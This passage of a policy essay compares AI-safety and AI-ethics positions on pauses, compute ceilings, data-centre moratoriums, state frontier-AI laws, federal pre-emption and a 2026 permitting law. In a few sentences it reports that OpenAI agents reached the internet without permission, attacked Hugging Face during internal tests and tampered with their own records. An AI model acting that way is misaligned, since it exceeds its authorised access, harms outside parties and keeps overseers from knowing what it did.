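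Nearly all the critics accept that AI companies are harming people, but they disagree about the rest of the argument for a slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that faster research adds much to the harm, because they think most of it comes from how people use AI. If they are right, their opposition to a pause is consistent. The incidents of 2026 count against their view, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal tests, which means the harm came from development itself.

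Gebru, Bender and their co-authors cannot easily use the same defense, because they argued in 2021 that the growth of language models was itself harmful. Their best reply is to dispute the third premise, since the pause proposed in 2023 would have left GPT-4 on sale and the workers behind it no better off. They also took no position on the pause, so they did not contradict themselves.

Sarah Myers West's objection in 2023 relied on the condition about better policies, because she thought hypothetical risks were distracting people from enforcing the law. Her objection depends on that claim, and the evidence on how legislators spend their time is limited. Other critics accept all four premises and the conclusion, so the charge does not apply to them. Food and Water Watch wants a halt on data centres, and the civil-society groups of September 2026 want one on frontier AI altogether.

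### The policy, its reasons and its sponsors

Critics of a pause letter may object to the pause, the reasons given for it, or the people who wrote it. Imagining the same policy with different reasons and different sponsors is one way to distinguish these objections. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably still oppose it. The four researchers who wrote the DAIR statement might well have signed a letter that proposed the same six-month pause because of stolen data and carbon emissions. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future believes the warnings about danger but distrusts the executives who give them, so changing the sponsors might matter much more to her than changing the reasons.

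Refusing to sign an open letter is easier to defend than voting against a bill. A letter has no legal force and consists largely of its reasons, so signing it mainly means endorsing them, whereas a legislator votes on what a law will do. The reasons for a bill still matter somewhat, because judges consult a law's stated purpose when its wording is unclear, and the people who campaigned for a new agency often end up working there.

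The charge would succeed against someone who thinks that training large models is harmful in itself, doesn't expect better laws soon, and campaigns against a pause only because of who proposed it. It is hard to name a prominent critic who fits that description.

### Which harms each policy would reduce

The third premise treats "harm" and "slowdown" as single things. The table divides each into types and gives a rough judgement of how much each policy would reduce each harm if companies obeyed. The compute ceiling is below today's frontier, as in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The last column assumes a law requiring companies to disclose their training data and suppliers and to pay for the damage their products do.

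| Harm | Six-month training pause | Compute ceiling | Data-centre moratorium | Transparency and liability law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions by systems in use | None | None | None | Large reduction |
| Exploitation of data workers | Little; some could lose work | Little | Little | Some |
| Energy use | Perhaps none | Some | Large reduction in new demand | Little |
| Copying of works | Short delay | Little | Little | Large reduction |
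| Concentrated power | Could go either way | Could go either way | Could get worse | Some |
| Loss of control | Short delay | Large reduction, while the ceiling holds | Delay that grows with time | Some |

The row on biased decisions is the critics' best evidence, because no form of slowdown would help. In the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly because a scoring system treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. That system was much smaller than a language model, so a ceiling on compute would not have applied to it.

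A training pause could leave energy use unchanged. Suppose a company uses 40% of its chips for training. If it switched those chips off, its electricity use might fall by about 40%, but if it used them to answer customers' questions instead, its electricity use would not fall. The company has already paid for the chips, so it would surely prefer to use them to serve paying customers.

A compute ceiling does little for writers because a small model can copy as many books as a large one. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model of 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes

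6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP,

which is less than a tenth of the upper limit in the draft treaty. Two trillion tokens are roughly 1.5 trillion words, or 15 million books of 100,000 words each. The developer would need approval and supervision, but the supervisors would be looking for dangerous abilities, not for copyright violations. A duty to disclose training data would help more, since authors can sue only if they find out that a company used their work.

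The data-centre moratorium would give the owners of existing data centres an advantage, because newcomers would have to rent from them. Taxi licence owners gained a similar advantage when New York City capped the number of licences. The price climbed until, by 2014, a single licence could sell for more than $1 million. The bill's sponsors could reduce the problem by regulating data-centre rents or taxing the extra profits.

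A training pause might even reduce data workers' income, because contractors pay many of them by the task and fewer new models could mean fewer tasks.

Liability law offers some protection against loss of control, but not enough for anyone who expects an irreversible accident. A strict duty to report could have brought in outsiders in May 2026, when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission, two months before they attacked Hugging Face.

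So premise three holds for only some harms. A critic who cares mostly about discrimination can be indifferent to a slowdown without contradiction, but one who objects mainly to the electricity demand of new data centres has a harder time explaining why construction should continue.

### Three laws on frontier AI

Positions on bills are a better guide than open letters, because a bill has details and its opponents have something to lose. California and New York have produced three important bills, none of which would have paused development.

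| Law | Main requirements | AI-safety groups | AI-ethics researchers | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Precautions against catastrophe, outside audits, the ability to shut a model down | Co-sponsored it | No common position | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic gave qualified support after amendments |
| California SB 53, signed September 2025 | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Co-sponsored it | No common position, but some worked on the expert report behind it | Anthropic supported it; OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European rules to be enough |
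| New York RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | Supported it | No common position | Investors and trade groups fought it; OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version |

SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also asked Governor Newsom to sign it, so support went well beyond people worried about superintelligence.

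The best-known AI-ethics researchers seem to have stayed largely out of the fight over the bill, but many of them would recognise an argument in Newsom's veto message. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. His objection is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor say about regulating uses, and it also suited the companies that had lobbied for a veto.

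Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener based much of SB 53 on their report. Its contributors included Rishi Bommasani, who later wrote *The missing quadrant* with Kapoor and Narayanan, and Deborah Raji, who had worked with Gebru and Mitchell on auditing facial recognition. The report did not endorse any bill, but both fields could accept its recommendations on transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblowers.

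SB 53 is narrow, however. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Hiring software that unfairly rejected a million applicants would not qualify. A loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone, so the only reason OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face attack is that the agents had tampered with their own records.

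New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that made it less strict and brought it close to SB 53. OpenAI welcomed the final law, but its president helps finance Leading the Future, a political fund whose first target was the congressional campaign of Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the law's two sponsors.

New York State's RAISE Act has already given business groups an argument against rules on present harms. When New York City's council considered ten AI proposals in October 2026, on matters such as chatbots and AI advertisements, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told it to ask whether they were necessary now that the state had the act. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, also complained of vague definitions and overlapping penalties. AI-ethics researchers had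 warned of this kind of distraction, although a lobby that disliked the proposals would have found other objections.

The AI Now Institute wants something stronger than any of the three laws. In May 2024 Kak and Myers West called for rules requiring companies to show that their products are safe before releasing them. A company that could not show this would have to wait until it could. The rules would stop releases rather than training, but they would put the burden of proof on companies, as supporters of a halt do, and the wait would have no six-month limit, unlike the pause proposed in the 2023 letter.

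### The fight over state laws

Both camps depend on state legislation because Congress has passed almost nothing on AI. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, and California and New York have passed laws to address catastrophic risk. In May 2025, the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill, which threatened all of this work.

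The climate organisation 350.org, Access Now, teachers' and actors' unions, and workers at Google's parent company signed a letter from Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group. They acknowledged that they would disagree on other parts of the budget bill, but wrote that "when it comes to this provision, we are united". The AI Now Institute testified against the moratorium, and AI-safety groups such as Encode and the Future of Life Institute also campaigned against it.

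The companies were divided over the moratorium. Dario Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in an article quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. OpenAI had earlier asked the Trump administration for federal pre-emption, a federal law that overrides state ones, according to a news report reproduced by Tech Oversight (2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium provision.

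Supporters of pre-emption soon tried again with a nearly identical clause in the annual defence bill. Congress removed it later in 2025 after state legislators and attorneys general protested, as Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026) recounts. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a trade in their draft Great American AI Act. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The offer tested the distraction claim. If AI-safety groups had accepted it, they would have gained federal rules on the risks they care about and left civil-rights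 groups to bear much of the burden.

Safety and civil-rights groups both objected to a bipartisan draft that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group complained the draft did too little about advanced AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, published a letter against pre-emption from more than 200 legislators in 42 states. In Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights attacked the draft for leaving out civil rights and warned that faulty systems would shut people out of jobs, housing and health care. The ACLU and the AI Now Institute also opposed the draft. AI Now signed a letter, published by Check My Ads, asking Congress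 to set a minimum standard and let states add to it.

By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a more generous compromise that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would still override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. On 16 September, the Center for AI Safety's political arm and the Future of Life Institute joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen in signing a letter to the Senate's leaders, published by ARI (2026). They asked for binding federal standards and independent audits, with states keeping the right to go further.

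Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026. A power to block models is much closer to what safety groups want than the duties in the June draft, so these groups may find the next version harder to reject.

### The federal permitting law

Pre-emption can also reach AI through laws on construction. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act speeds up permits for power lines, pipelines, solar farms and other large projects. Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced it in September 2026. The Senate passed it on 19 November by 62 votes to 33, and the House on 1 December by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favour. President Trump signed it on 3 December.

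*President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) reports that the law restricts lawsuits over permits and shortens environmental reviews. It makes existing permits harder to revoke, which renewable-energy companies wanted, and gives the federal government more power to approve large transmission lines. Critics object that it reduces the role of Native American tribes in reviews of historic sites. Little of the text is about AI, but *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy* (Blum, 2026) calls the law "very much a data center bill", because a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to building data centers.

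In return, federal regulators will make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid improvements they need. Edwards (2026) reports in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* that Senator Martin Heinrich, a sponsor of the bill, expects data centres to contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under the old rules.

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (2026) calls the law a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. The statement also objects that the law overrides the few powers local, state and tribal authorities have over technology companies, and that it speeds up data-centre construction in exchange for token protection for people who pay electricity bills.

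"Token" is harsh but defensible, since an extra $35 billion over ten years is $3.5 billion a year, and the largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions a year on data centres and equipment. "Bailout" is less apt, because a bailout normally rescues a company that cannot pay its debts, and this law mostly removes delays. The complaint about local powers has some support. The Salt Lake Tribune expects people in Utah to find data centres harder to fight (*Trump signs Mike Lee’s bill that could make it harder to stop*, 2026). But a town can still refuse to rezone a field under its own land-use law, because faster federal permits do not oblige it to approve the change.

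In this statement, the AI Now Institute supported a form of AI slowdown by praising voters for electing representatives who back data-centre moratoriums. This was consistent with Myers West's objection to the pause letter three years earlier, because the institute's reasons in 2026 were electricity bills and local democracy rather than hypothetical risks.

Supporters of a compute ceiling have their own reason to dislike BAAJA, because every new data centre is another site for inspectors to monitor. They and the environmental groups could have opposed it together without agreeing about superintelligence.

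### Prospects for an alliance

The legislators behind the state laws have moved towards the AI-safety side. On 3 September 2026, the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban on superintelligence, Bores, Wiener and three colleagues from New York and Illinois asked all frontier laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for slowing down, with outside verification. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) argues that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, because AI is advancing faster than governments can act.

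The lawmakers say that the framework should not replace legislation, but they leave its terms to the companies, which will not reassure anyone who fears a cartel. Their statement also does not mention discrimination, working conditions or electricity. It is a much weaker basis for an alliance than the letters on pre-emption, whose signatories ask for something that both camps need.

Bender and Hanna oppose such an alliance in any form. On 16 November 2026 they devoted an episode of their podcast to BAAJA and the Democrats. In their summary, they write that voters rejected data centres and AI enthusiasts, and that leading Democrats responded by moving closer to both the technology industry and "'AI safety' grifters".

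They have a point about the Democrats and the industry, since Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, voted for BAAJA with 14 colleagues. But their description of safety groups is much too broad. Several of those groups had spent the summer and autumn asking for mandatory standards and defending state laws, often against the wishes of AI companies. Some take money from wealthy effective altruists, which is a reason to examine their proposals closely but does not make them allies of OpenAI.

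The academic fields are further apart than the campaign groups. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of the collaborations they studied stayed within safety or within ethics. If researchers had chosen partners without regard to field, the figure would have been about 51%. Contact between the fields depends on a few people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a single field rose to 89.7%.

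Roytburg and Miller's headline figure probably exaggerates the division, though. It follows exactly from their separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) if every collaboration is either within one field or between the two. That assumption doesn't account for the many researchers who work on both, so Roytburg and Miller seem either to have excluded them or to have assigned each of them to one field. Co-authorship is also a poor measure of political agreement, since researchers can sign the same letter as Public Citizen without having written a conference paper with it.

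They also mention that engineers in AI safety often find calls for justice or inclusion too general to build into a system, while ethics researchers suspect that anything an engineer can build in will miss the point. A law on whistleblowers or audits avoids this practical obstacle because neither side has to turn its values into code.

A broad coalition would have public support. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and only 9% preferred faster development. In a poll commissioned by the Future of Life Institute that autumn, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. The institute campaigns for a ban, so the Gallup figure is more trustworthy, but Gallup asked about rules, not a halt.

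The wording of such polls strongly affects their results. In April 2023 YouGov found that 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, while the research group Rethink Priorities found 51% in favour of a pause and 25% against. Respondents could support a slowdown without giving anything up, since none of these surveys asked them to accept higher prices or fewer jobs in return.

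Votes are better evidence. According to Edwards, data centres were an important issue in races and ballot measures across the United States in November 2026. Those voters were worried about electricity, water and noise. Many may also fear losing control of AI, but a vote on a local building project cannot show how many do, or whether they would support a halt on training elsewhere.
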